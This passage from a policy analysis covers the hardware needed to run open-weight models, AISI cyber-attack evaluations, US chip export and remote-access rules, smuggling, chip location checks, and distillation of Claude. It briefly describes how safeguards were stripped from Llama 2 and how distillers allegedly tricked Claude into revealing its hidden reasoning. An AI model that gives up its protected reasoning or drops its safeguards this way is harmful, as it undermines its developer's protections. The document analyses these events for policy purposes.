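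The same rule gives a rough minimum for running K3 on Nvidia's H100 chips. At 30% of peak speed, the rate assumed earlier for training, one H100 could process about 1,425 K3 tokens a second. That is enough for 28 sessions, each a conversation or a working agent, at 50 tokens a second each. Many sessions can share one set of weights in memory.

| K3 sessions at once | H100 chips, at least | Power for the chips alone |
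|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 13 kilowatts |
| 1,000 | 35 | 25 kilowatts |
| 10,000 | 350 | 250 kilowatts |
| 100,000 | 3,500 | 2.5 megawatts |
| 1,000,000 | 35,000 | 25 megawatts |

Real services would need more chips, perhaps several times more, because chips that generate text spend much of their time waiting for data from memory, and each session needs its own memory. With 35 chips, a thousand sessions would have only about 1.4 gigabytes each, which may be too little for long tasks.

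Running a thousand sessions of K3 takes little more hardware than running one, so a group that can run the model at all can run many. Chips become a serious obstacle only at around 100,000 sessions or more. A million sessions would need a site that inspectors can find by its power use.

The Chinese business outlet Yicai reported on 19 July that Moonshot itself had stopped taking new consumer subscriptions because it was short of computing power (吕, 2026, *Kimi K3部署能力突破英伟达生态，完成45纳米推理芯片原型设计*). The shortage extends beyond China. *The Epoch Brief* (2026), a newsletter from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found in June that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than supply. Supply is growing quickly too. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, so counting operations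 alone now understates how much work new chips can do.

### Training the weights further

Further training can range from a small adjustment to something close to a new model. Fine-tuning K3 on 10 million tokens of a company's documents would take about 6 × 10^18 operations, which the 18 chips that hold it could complete in less than half an hour. Adjusting every weight would need far more memory, because training also stores intermediate results and a record of how each weight is changing. Wallstreetcn puts the total for K3 at tens of terabytes. Engineers often avoid this memory requirement by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small set of additional ones.

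Removing safeguards is at the cheap end of this range. In 2023 Simon Lermen and colleagues removed them from a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model for less than $200.

Making a model substantially better takes much more computing power. Training K2 on 10% more text would take 512 H100s about 23 days, or a single eight-chip server about four years. Extra text alone might improve the model only slightly, and the recipient would also need good data and people who know how to use it.

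Running a model can take far less hardware than training it. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a plan to train A.X K2, a Korean model built for a government programme, for about 70 days on 512 Nvidia B200 chips. One server with eight of these chips would need more than 12 years to do the same training. But the finished model's 688 billion parameters take up 344 gigabytes at four bits each, which fits comfortably on that server.

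### Why the chips behind a copy still matter

Two people with the same weights may get different results if one has more computing power. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and agents plan, try things and correct their mistakes, so both can do better work with more computing power. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measured this in *More compute, more capability* by running models on the same tasks with increasing token limits. On software engineering tests, raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25%. Models solved about 8% of AISI's narrow cyber tasks only when they could use at least 10 million tokens, and a few tasks needed as many as 50 million.

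AISI also estimated the longest cyber task a model could complete with an 80% chance of success, measured by the time a human expert would take. Raising the token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million lengthened this from about 2 hours to about 14 for models at the current frontier. Someone with only enough computing power for the smaller limit therefore has, in practice, a weaker model. Newer models gained more from the extra tokens than older ones, so a shortage of chips may hold users back more as models improve.

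Longer tasks need more tokens. AISI roughly estimates that an agent needs thousands of tokens for a job that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour's job, and billions for a week's job. Writing a billion tokens one after another at 50 a second would take 231 days. A real agent would be faster, because it reads many of its tokens instead of writing them and can sometimes split the work into parallel attempts. But an organisation that wants to finish hundreds of such projects every week will need many chips.

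Extra computing power helps more with some tasks than others. On HealthBench, a healthcare test, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI thinks the gains are largest where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or testing an attack, and smallest where feedback is weak or absent. More chips would therefore probably improve a model's hacking more than its advice on laboratory work, though one healthcare test is weak evidence about biology.

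These budgets are still tiny compared with training. Processing 100 million tokens with K2 takes about 6.4 × 10^18 operations, roughly two millionths of what Moonshot used to train it. Inference scaling increases the computing power needed for each difficult task, but the amount needed for a single task can still be small.

### How cheap a serious attack has become

AISI has tested models on "The Last Ones", a simulated company network that takes an attacker 32 steps to cross. It estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. A run of 100 million tokens cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro at the developers' advertised prices, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. Neither model typically completed all the steps. Kimi K3 later completed them in one of ten attempts, after evaluators had given it initial access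 to the network, according to TechInformed.

These prices come from companies that keep their chips busy by serving many customers at once. A criminal with three rented servers and one task would pay more for each token, but running more attempts on the same servers would lower that cost.

The clearest result so far comes from closed models. On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that the two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated network in every completed run. Unlike The Last Ones, this network had strong security controls and no weakness that AISI had planted. The median cost with GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

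AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, there was no security team to respond, and a setup error gave the models a head start. A defended company would be harder to attack. But even if a real attack needed a hundred times as many tokens, it would cost about $17,000, which many criminal groups could pay. OpenAI has not released these models' weights. If a developer later publishes a model with similar ability and computing needs, a shortage of chips will not stop attackers from using it this way.

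Open models can already do some of this work on real software. In October 2026, Epoch AI's researchers gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet shipped to users. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the model turned them into working attacks on six releases. Each attack cost roughly $1,000 and needed only one click from the victim.

### What fits on a gaming card

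Smaller models further reduce the hardware needed. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that one gaming card costing less than $2,500, such as Nvidia's RTX 5090, could run models that matched the best models of 6 to 12 months earlier. LG's EXAONE 4.0, with 32 billion parameters, scored 74% on a test of graduate-level science questions in July 2025, seven months after OpenAI's o1, a leading closed model, scored 75%. At four bits per weight, EXAONE's weights take up 16 gigabytes, half of the card's memory.

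Epoch AI warns that developers are more likely to tune small models for particular tests, so the real lag may be somewhat longer. It is also easier to prepare a model for exam questions than for a long attack on an unfamiliar network. In *The Desktop Frontier*, Osman (2026) forecasts that a single RTX 5090 gaming card will be able to run something as capable as GLM-5.2 in roughly 18 months, or around the end of 2027. On AISI's narrow cyber tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the best closed models of February 2026. The card would therefore reach that level about 22 months after the frontier did, a much longer lag than Epoch AI estimates. Small models may lag further behind on agent work, or Osman may be cautious.

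One way to shrink a model is to cut parts out of it and train what remains to imitate the original. *Pruning and Distilling Mixture-of-Experts into Dense Language Models* (2026) applied this to three open models with 16 to 31 billion parameters and produced versions with 2.4 to 3.6 billion. Each small version has about as many parameters as the original uses for each token, so it saves memory but little computation. A similar cut would reduce K3 to about 104 billion parameters, or 52 gigabytes at four bits per parameter, which fits on one 80-gigabyte chip. It is unclear how much of K3's ability would survive, because the removed or merged experts also hold some of what it has learned.

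Costs fall even for people who keep using large models. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the price of reaching a given score on leading tests has fallen by a factor of 5 to 10 each year, through better hardware, more efficient methods and economic forces such as competition. If the cost of attacking networks fell at the same rate, AISI's $168 task would cost $2 to $7 in two years. The current shortage of computing power could slow that decline, but only a severe shortage would put a $168 task out of reach.

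### Which harms depend on the number of chips

Some harms need only one copy of a model running briefly. The clearest example is a software exploit, which an attacker can use on every machine that still has the flaw once the model has written it. The $1,000 pays for the first attack, and repeating it costs almost nothing. Instructions for a biological weapon would also take few tokens, and the remaining obstacles are in the laboratory. Keeping chips scarce does little to prevent either harm. Once the weights are public, protection has to come from resilience measures such as faster software updates and DNA screening.

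Other harms take new work for each victim. An agent that breaks into company networks has to explore each one, and an agent that defrauds people has to talk to each of them. The cost rises with the number of victims, so a thousand intrusions at $168 each would cost $168,000 and a million would cost $168 million. The supply of chips limits these harms only at a large scale. A thousand agents running K3 might need only a few dozen chips, or a few hundred if the real requirement is ten times the minimum. A criminal group would probably run out of people to launder the money before it ran out of chips.

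Chips matter most to a state or a large company that wants to use AI as a whole workforce. Planning for an army, analysing everything its sensors collect or automating much of a country's research could take hundreds of thousands of sessions at once, many with large token budgets. A country that downloads K3 but has few AI chips can provide a capable assistant to only a small part of its government. A rival with the same weights and ten times as many chips can run ten times as many agents, or let each one work ten times as long. It can also train the model further, which the first country may be unable to do on a useful scale.

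Mass surveillance may need less computing power than these uses because much of it can run on small models. On the assumptions used above, K3 would need about 800 H100s to read a billion messages a day, averaging 100 tokens each. A model with 3.3 billion active parameters, such as the Qwen3 model in the compression study, would need about 26. The smaller model would make more mistakes, but a government looking for people to investigate might accept them.

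Hendrycks and colleagues aim their chip controls mainly at terrorist groups and small hostile states. Once capable weights are public, these controls are least useful against the smallest of these groups, because they need the fewest chips. The controls could still stop such groups from training a leading model themselves, but they would have a larger effect on states that want to use AI throughout their economies and armed forces.

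## Whether chip and cloud controls hold back the makers of open models

Chip controls could affect the training of new models, but they can't take back weights that people have already downloaded. The Chinese companies that publish the strongest weights depend partly on American-designed chips that the US government restricts. The restrictions might stop these companies from publishing strong models, delay publication, or limit what anyone can do with the weights afterwards. Each effect needs separate evidence, because a developer can be badly short of chips and still publish every model it trains.

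### From the first controls to the H200

The first broad controls date from 7 October 2022, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began to require a licence for sending China any chip that combined high computing power with very fast links to other chips. Nvidia slowed the links and legally sold the resulting chip, the H800, to Chinese customers. In October 2023 BIS dropped the test of link speed, which brought the H800 under control, and extended the licence requirement to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. Nvidia then designed the H20, which had about 15% of the computing power of its H100 but faster memory, making it poor for training but good for running finished models. The Trump administration restricted the H20 in April 2025, then reversed that decision in July.

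The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (January 2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, was meant to close the routes through third countries. Officials abandoned the rule that May and promised a replacement, but for the next 18 months companies could not be sure which parts of the old rule still applied, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an analysis by the American law firm Morrison Foerster.

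Policy towards China then loosened. In December 2025 President Trump announced that his government would license sales of the H200, which has the same computing power as the H100 but more memory. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect in January. Under the conditions in the Federal Register, exporters may ship to China at most half as many of a given chip as are shipped to American customers, and the buyer must screen its own customers to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely. The government also takes 25% of the price, according to Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right* (2026).

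The policy of allowing H200 sales to China may have changed little. No H200 had reached China under it by late February, because neither government had finished its reviews. Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Nvidia had stopped selling the licensed chips by December, although it earned $2.4 billion in China in the previous quarter from less advanced ones.

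### The gap in cloud access

All these rules concerned the shipping of chips. A Chinese company that couldn't import an advanced chip could still rent time on one in another country. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) describes this loophole. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, said that China had exploited such gaps for years (Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026).

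An interim final rule, in force since 19 November 2026, is meant to close this gap. The Treasury and the National Security Council directed its writing, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). The rule requires a licence for some chip exports, not for the renting itself. An exporter needs one if it knows that advanced chips will go to a data centre that gives "significant" computing power to companies from Macau or from countries under an American arms embargo, including China and Russia. The test is where a company or its ultimate parent has its headquarters, so a Chinese developer can't avoid the rule by renting through a subsidiary in Singapore.

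A data centre that takes on such customers later also needs a licence. A data centre that had such customers before the rule must get a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or face export restrictions. Officials will decide applications case by case, so they can approve some.

By Morrison Foerster's account, computing power is "significant" above 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. For an H100 doing 16-bit arithmetic, this is

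990 × 16 = 15,840

so the threshold equals about 758 H100s, or about 333 of Nvidia's newer B200s.

The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the Bureau of Industry and Security sees a higher risk that buyers will pass them on. Companies with American headquarters or parents are exempt if the exporter reports the transaction. Countries that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions or tighter licensing.

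Factories that make chips to other companies' designs must presume that an advanced chip is a restricted AI chip unless they have certain grounds to think otherwise. The rule also removes some of those grounds for designers from countries that need a licence.

### What a Chinese developer can still rent

The threshold leaves room for a fairly large training run. If chips sustain 30% of their peak speed, as assumed earlier, 12 million TPP of 16-bit computing delivers

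(12,000,000 / 16) × 10^12 × 0.3 ≈ 2.25 × 10^17

operations a second. Training Kimi K2, one of the leading open models of 2025, took about 3.0 × 10^24 operations, which would take about five months at that rate. K3 would take at least 16 months, even if Moonshot trained it on no more text than K2, and a run of 10^26 operations would take 14 years. A developer could therefore repeat last year's work on rented chips without anyone needing a licence for those rentals, but it could not keep up with the frontier that way.

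It might try to rent just under the threshold at several sites. BIS adds together "linked" data centres, those that share work and data as a single system. A training run spread over several sites would probably link them, because its parts have to exchange results constantly. Separate jobs, such as answering customers' questions in different regions or generating training data, would not need such links.

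The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, the programs that choose which products or videos people see. The chips that run a video app can also train a language model, so the exemption works only if the data centre's operator knows what its customer is running. The main licence requirement has a similar weakness because it depends on what the exporter knows about the end customer, and front companies are set up to hide that customer from the exporter.

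Data centres inside the United States appear to fall outside the rule, because it covers exports and transfers abroad. A Chinese company could therefore, in principle, rent chips in the United States from an American cloud provider. American officials could watch that more easily than a rental in Johor, but the company would still get the computing power that the controls are meant to deny it.

### Signs of a shortage

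In late November 2026 Reuters reported delays at Z.ai and Moonshot, which make two of the strongest families of open models. The new rule is unlikely to be the whole cause, although the timing fits. Data centres that already served Chinese companies had until February to get a licence, and Moonshot had turned away new subscribers for lack of computing power in July, four months before the rule existed. But the rule may have led some cautious suppliers to cut off Chinese customers early.

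Chinese developers have complained about chips for years. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money. In its December 2025 report on V3.2, DeepSeek said the model knew less about the world than leading closed models because the company had used less computing power to train it. In January 2026 Lin Junyang, who then led Alibaba's Qwen models, said serving customers used up most of his team's computing power, while OpenAI could devote a great deal of its own to research. Lin put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the leading American ones within three to five years at 20% or less.

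These statements call for some skepticism, because a company that trails its rivals has a reason to blame its suppliers, and one with smuggled chips has a reason to understate how many it has. DeepSeek's statement is the most persuasive because the company names a specific weakness that more training would plausibly fix.

A shortage also doesn't prove that the controls work, since American companies are short of computing power too. Lin's comparison with OpenAI is more useful than Moonshot's closed subscriptions, because the controls are meant to leave Chinese companies with less computing power than their rivals.

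### Smuggled chips, front companies and Huawei

The controls are being evaded, and the head of the company that designs most of the chips now agrees. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that smugglers were bringing computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He said that Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed would divert them. The committee's chairman, Tim Scott, cited reports that Chinese developers were using American chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

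Much of the hearing concerned Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore which McQue says is suspected of selling Chinese companies remote access to American chips. Nvidia stopped supplying it in June 2025. Huang told senators that inspectors got the impression that Megaspeed "did not want us to look at some of the boxes", but that he did not believe it had diverted chips.

The Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian firms to its Entity List on 23 November 2026, according to *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 study by the American research company Rhodium Group. The listing came 17 months after Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, long enough for a cluster to train several models.

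Estimates of the scale of chip smuggling into China vary widely. The think tank CNAS estimated in 2025 that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into the country during 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. If all 140,000 were H100s, they would fill seven clusters of 20,000 chips each.

*The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from CSIS, another Washington think tank, gives a much larger figure of over 1 million Nvidia chips reaching China through grey markets since October 2022. But this figure counts chips that Nvidia had downgraded to sell legally in China. It is therefore a poor measure of how many restricted chips arrived there.

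The largest single leak of chips may have come from the manufacturer TSMC. CSIS cites allegations that Huawei, the leading Chinese designer of AI chips, used front companies to obtain more than 2 million chips from TSMC. Huawei's Ascend 910C processor combines two chips of this kind, so 2 million could have supplied about a million processors. An American official told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 Ascend processors that year. At that rate, a million would take five years to make. The November rule's stricter presumption for chip factories addresses this route, but it can't recover any chips already delivered.

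Whether Huawei can replace that supply matters more each year. According to the Brookings commentary, Z.ai's GLM-5 relied entirely on Chinese chips. If that is true of training as well as running the model, it would be a serious failure of the controls, since training is much harder to move to new hardware. The commentary's larger argument, that superintelligence is not close because AI progress has hit a wall, has not held up, since models improved quickly during 2026.

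Chinese companies have also trained strong models on chips they could once buy legally. DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s for V3, the model behind the January 2025 release that surprised American investors, and Moonshot trained K2 on H800s too. CSIS says that DeepSeek has also used smuggled hardware. Because the export threshold was badly drawn, Nvidia could sell the H800 for about a year, and companies were still training leading open models on it nearly two years after BIS restricted it. A cluster of DeepSeek's size would have a TPP of about 32 million, so renting one abroad today would require a licence.

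### Counting and locating chips

BIS can't stop smuggling without knowing where the chips are. The nuclear comparison is more helpful here than it was for weights, because a chip is a single object that nobody can copy, so inspectors can account for it much as they do for a fuel assembly. If a data centre's records show 10,000 chips and an inspector finds 9,500, 500 are missing.

The inspector doesn't need to examine every one. If a fraction f of the recorded chips has gone and the inspector checks n of them at random, the chance of finding at least one gap is roughly

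1 − (1 − f)^n

If 5% of chips are missing, an inspector who checks 59 chips has a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. This assumes that the operator doesn't know which chips the inspector will choose and that serial numbers are hard to fake.

Chips can also report where they are, as Hendrycks and colleagues propose. A nearby server of known location sends a chip a question and times the answer. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres a millisecond, so if the reply takes r milliseconds, the chip can be no farther away than

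d = 200 × r / 2 = 100r kilometres

Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip in Shenzhen would need at least 26 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore, while a chip in Singapore could answer in one or two. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, estimates that locating chips by response time is accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). This is enough to distinguish a chip in Singapore from one in China, but not always from one in a Malaysian data centre just across the strait.

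CSIS reports the objection that smugglers could fool the check with proxies or artificial delays. A delay would not help them much, because it only makes the chip look farther away. A proxy in Singapore could answer for a chip in Shenzhen only if it had the secret key the chip uses to sign its replies, so the method is about as secure as that key.

Cost is also a weak objection. CSIS estimates that the firmware update would cost under $1 million and a worldwide network of 100 to 500 servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. By comparison, designing one leading AI chip costs more than $500 million.

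Other objections to location checks are harder to answer. Many data centres keep their chips off the internet for security, and large cloud companies rarely run all their chips at once, so a chip that doesn't respond may be neither stolen nor broken. Location checks can expose smuggling, but they don't show who is renting a chip. CSIS points out that a chip in Singapore might be used by an American university or a Chinese military contractor.

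Buyers may also dislike chips that report to the United States. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoor security risks" in its H20 chip, which Nvidia denied. CSIS fears that customers in other countries might turn to suppliers they consider more neutral.

Nvidia already has a tool of this kind, Fleet Intelligence. It uses server data and communication delays to judge whether chips are where they should be, and it covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). This is a small share of the millions Nvidia has sold. Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026) reports Nvidia's announcement on 30 November that newer cloud companies outside the United States would have to use the tool and that Nvidia would apply the remote-access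 rule worldwide. Nvidia gave no start date.

The Chip Security Act, first introduced in May 2025, would make such checks a legal requirement. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster said Nvidia representatives told him privately that the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

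A House committee's March version of the bill would let the Commerce Department choose among location signals, on-site audits and other methods. It would also require companies to report any chip whose location they couldn't confirm, including cases of tampering. Rehman (2026), a campaigner who disclaims legal expertise, makes two convincing criticisms of this version in the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*. First, the committee's version calls for "periodic" audits without requiring them to be random or at short notice, which would give operators time to hide violations. Second, it gives Commerce a year to impose the first requirements, twice as long as the original bill, and up to about four years to impose stronger ones.

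The same version would allow, but not require, Commerce to record the location and user of every advanced chip exported. The other measures need such a registry to be useful. An auditor who finds 9,500 chips can't tell that 500 are missing without a reliable record that there should be 10,000. Unlike a registry of copied weights, a chip registry could also be complete, at least for chips exported after it began.

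In early December 2026 the Act was close to passing. Congressional leaders had agreed to add it to the annual defence bill, and Scott signalled support for the chip measures on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal describes two companion bills. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales to China of chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwell generation for at least 18 months, act against remote use, and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. The MATCH Act would restrict the sale and servicing of chipmaking machines and give allies 150 days to align their rules. None of the three bills was yet law.

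### What the rules do to the next release

The chip rules don't forbid Chinese companies to publish their weights, and the 2026 releases show that the chip shortage hasn't stopped them from doing so. The shortage may even encourage open release. A developer that can't serve all its customers, as Moonshot couldn't in July, gives up less revenue by letting other companies run its model. Open release also lets outside developers improve Chinese models, as the Jamestown Foundation points out, and that help matters more when chips are scarce. Tighter controls could therefore lead to weaker models that companies are more willing to publish.

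The controls restrict some users of released weights more than others. The November rule limits how much overseas computing power Moonshot can rent to serve K3, but a German cloud company can download the same weights and serve them to German customers on as many chips as it can buy.

The case for the controls therefore rests mainly on delay, and Rhodium Group has tried to estimate how far behind they might keep China. It compares the computing power installed in the United States with all the computing power available to Chinese companies under two policies. Under the transactional policy, President Trump lets Chinese companies rent American chips through large American cloud providers. Under the strict policy, the government acts against smuggling and remote access and withdraws the H200 licences.

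A gap in computing power can be turned into a rough delay. If the frontier's training compute grows by a factor of g each year, a country with 1/R of the leader's computing power reaches today's level after

t = log(R) / log(g) years

Sastry and colleagues found a doubling about every six months, so g is 4. The table gives Rhodium's ratios and, in brackets, the delay this formula implies for each.

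| Policy | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chip production grows slowly | 2030, if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 7 times (17 months) | 5 times (14 months) | 3 times (10 months) |
| Strict | 12 times (22 months) | 17 times (25 months) | 5 times (14 months) |

By this calculation, strict enforcement gains about five extra months in 2027 and between four and eleven in 2030. The comparison assumes that Chinese production grows at the same pace under both policies. Huang and others argue that tighter controls would speed up China's drive to make its own chips. If strict controls did turn slow growth into fast growth, the gap in 2030 would be fivefold, the same as under the transactional policy with slow growth. The MATCH Act is meant to prevent that outcome by restricting the machines that Chinese factories need.

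Rhodium expects a muddled policy between the two, because Washington fears Chinese retaliation and the president's advisers disagree. Wessner's CSIS report, *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition* (2026), accepts that controls can slow China but argues that they can't secure a lasting American lead without sustained investment in American innovation. The earlier CSIS study recommends putting more effort into investigators, intelligence and rules for cloud companies than into hardware requirements. Neither think tank's position conflicts with Rhodium's figures, which also show a lead that lasts only if it is continually renewed.

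Chip experts can't settle how much a few months' delay is worth, because that depends on the effect of AI systems that help to build their successors. Rhodium describes a dispute over this effect. Anthropic and others believe such systems may soon give the leader a decisive advantage, in which case five months could matter enormously. Huang's side regards them as another step in ordinary progress. On either view, the delay has some value for a government that only wants time to patch software before a dangerous ability becomes public.

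The formula also overestimates the delay. Rhodium estimates that the United States had about six times China's computing power before any tightening of controls. That ratio implies a delay of nearly 16 months, but recent estimates put the lag of the best open models well under a year. Chinese developers may be using their chips more efficiently, or putting a larger share of them into a few training runs. They can also save computing power by training on the answers of American models, which chip controls don't prevent.

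## Copying a model's abilities through its answers

Even if a developer guards its model's weights perfectly, others can still copy much of what the model can do. If the developer sells access to the model, customers can save its answers and train another model on them. Researchers call this distillation, and call the stronger model the "teacher" and the weaker one the "student". Companies routinely distil their own models into smaller and cheaper versions; the dispute is about developers who secretly distil somebody else's.

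### How a student learns from a teacher

The developer collects prompts in an area where its own model is weak, such as repairing software. It sends them to the teacher, throws out the bad answers and trains the student to reproduce the rest. For each answer, training reduces

L = −Σ log p(y_t | x, y_1, …, y_{t−1})

where x is the prompt, y_t is the answer's t-th token, and p is the probability that the student gives to that token after seeing everything before it. Developers use the same calculation to train a language model on text from the internet.

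In the original method, from 2015, the student model learns the probabilities the teacher model assigns to every possible next token. Someone copying a commercial model usually has only the text of its answers. Commercial services don't reveal enough for the 2015 method, according to *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, a February 2026 Interconnects essay by Nathan Lambert, who worked on the open model Olmo 3.

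The most valuable text is the reasoning that a model writes before its answer, because it shows the student how to reach that answer. Developers therefore often hide or summarise it. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026) reports a test in which Anthropic trained students on its own model, Claude Opus 4.8. A student that saw the full reasoning scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, while one that saw only summaries scored 71.8%. This 8.6-point difference measures the effect of hiding the reasoning. Measuring the whole gain from distillation would also require the student's score before it learned anything from Claude.

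A teacher model can also help a student model without giving it anything to imitate, by writing practice tasks, grading the student's attempts or cleaning up data the developer already has.

### What carries over and what doesn't

Lambert calls the gains "jagged". A developer with little experience in some skill can improve a lot by copying the leader, but researchers have often seen training on a teacher's answers make a student worse. Some of the gain may also be superficial. *Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026) cites a 2025 finding by Lippmann and Yang that much of the improvement in students' reasoning comes from copying the teacher's style.

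An experiment at the AI company CTGT gives another reason for caution. *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher* (Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla, 2026) describes training an American open model on answers from DeepSeek V4 Flash. The trained model became better at financial reasoning, but a version trained on the American model's own answers reached the same score, so the stronger teacher added nothing measurable. The teacher's censorship didn't carry over either. DeepSeek's model was 45 points more censored on questions sensitive to China than on matched controls, while the students stayed at the original American model's level.

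Anthropic says that copying a model through its answers can pass on dangerous abilities without the safeguards. In its own research, distilled models got better at biology and hacking even when the answers they were trained on contained little about either subject. This is plausible because better general reasoning helps with most subjects, while a distilled model has to learn refusals from examples that the copier has no reason to collect.

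### Anthropic's accusations

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of them, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the companies allegedly went through resellers that run large networks of fake accounts.

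The September report, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), alleged much heavier use:

| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Fraudulent accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | Over 3,500 at the daily peak |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 5,380 in one network |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | No figure |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 273 in one ten-day campaign |
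| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 |

These add up to nearly 190 million exchanges, about 12 times the February figure. This total is a rough guide to how much training material the companies obtained. Anthropic says that Moonshot secretly passed almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude in ten days and showed the customers Claude's replies as Kimi's. Moonshot allegedly saved at least some of these exchanges for training, but it is unclear how many. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up text it had already harvested. On the other hand, SenseTime allegedly bought transcripts from data vendors, which wouldn't show up as its own traffic.

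The report also describes how Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly extracted Claude's hidden reasoning. Claude returns a coded reference to its reasoning so that it can continue from it later in a conversation. The two companies allegedly saved the reference, opened a new session and got Claude to turn it back into the full text.

Neither of Anthropic's accounts includes a reply from the accused companies. Anthropic competes with them and supports chip controls, so it has an interest in how people interpret the numbers. It says it traced the February campaigns through internet addresses, account data and, in some cases, evidence from other companies. OpenAI and Google have also reported distillation campaigns against their own models, so the general pattern is more credible than any single count.

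### The safeguards of October 2026

On 12 October, Anthropic announced in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) that new measures had cut the data harvested by distillers by about 90 to 99%. The company measured this reduction in reasoning tokens, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026).

One measure, "preserved thinking", stops customers from editing the conversation that comes before Claude's reasoning, which is a common way to trick the model into revealing that reasoning. The measure at first covered only accounts opened after 31 August, but Anthropic now applies it to every account that uses its programming interface for Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. A separate filter blocks extraction attempts and, according to 许, wrongly blocks fewer than one request in 1,000. Accounts that keep trying face tighter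 limits and have to pay for the blocked requests. Anthropic has also banned tens of thousands of accounts, and says it gave up meaningful revenue by turning distillers away.

Anthropic can measure a 99% cut only in the extraction it detects, and 1% of the original harvest would still be a large amount of data. Lambert assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens for each exchange. At that length, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would contain 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens, and 1% of that would be 15 to 38 billion. Olmo 3's developers fine-tuned it on about 20 billion tokens. Much of the harvest was probably repetitive, so this comparison shows only that a small remainder could still be useful.

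Distillers can also move to a less protected model. Anthropic says that Zhipu gave up trying to copy Fable's hacking abilities and turned to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's model, because Zhipu's staff thought those models had weaker safeguards.

Academic researchers are trying to make a model's answers less useful for training other models. In *Antidistillation Sampling*, Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025) changed how the teacher model chose tokens so that a student model learned less from its reasoning while the teacher stayed accurate. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) found that the teacher has to reason properly first and then damage the written reasoning. When the researchers only told it to write poor reasoning, students scored within 3 percentage points of those trained on clean text.

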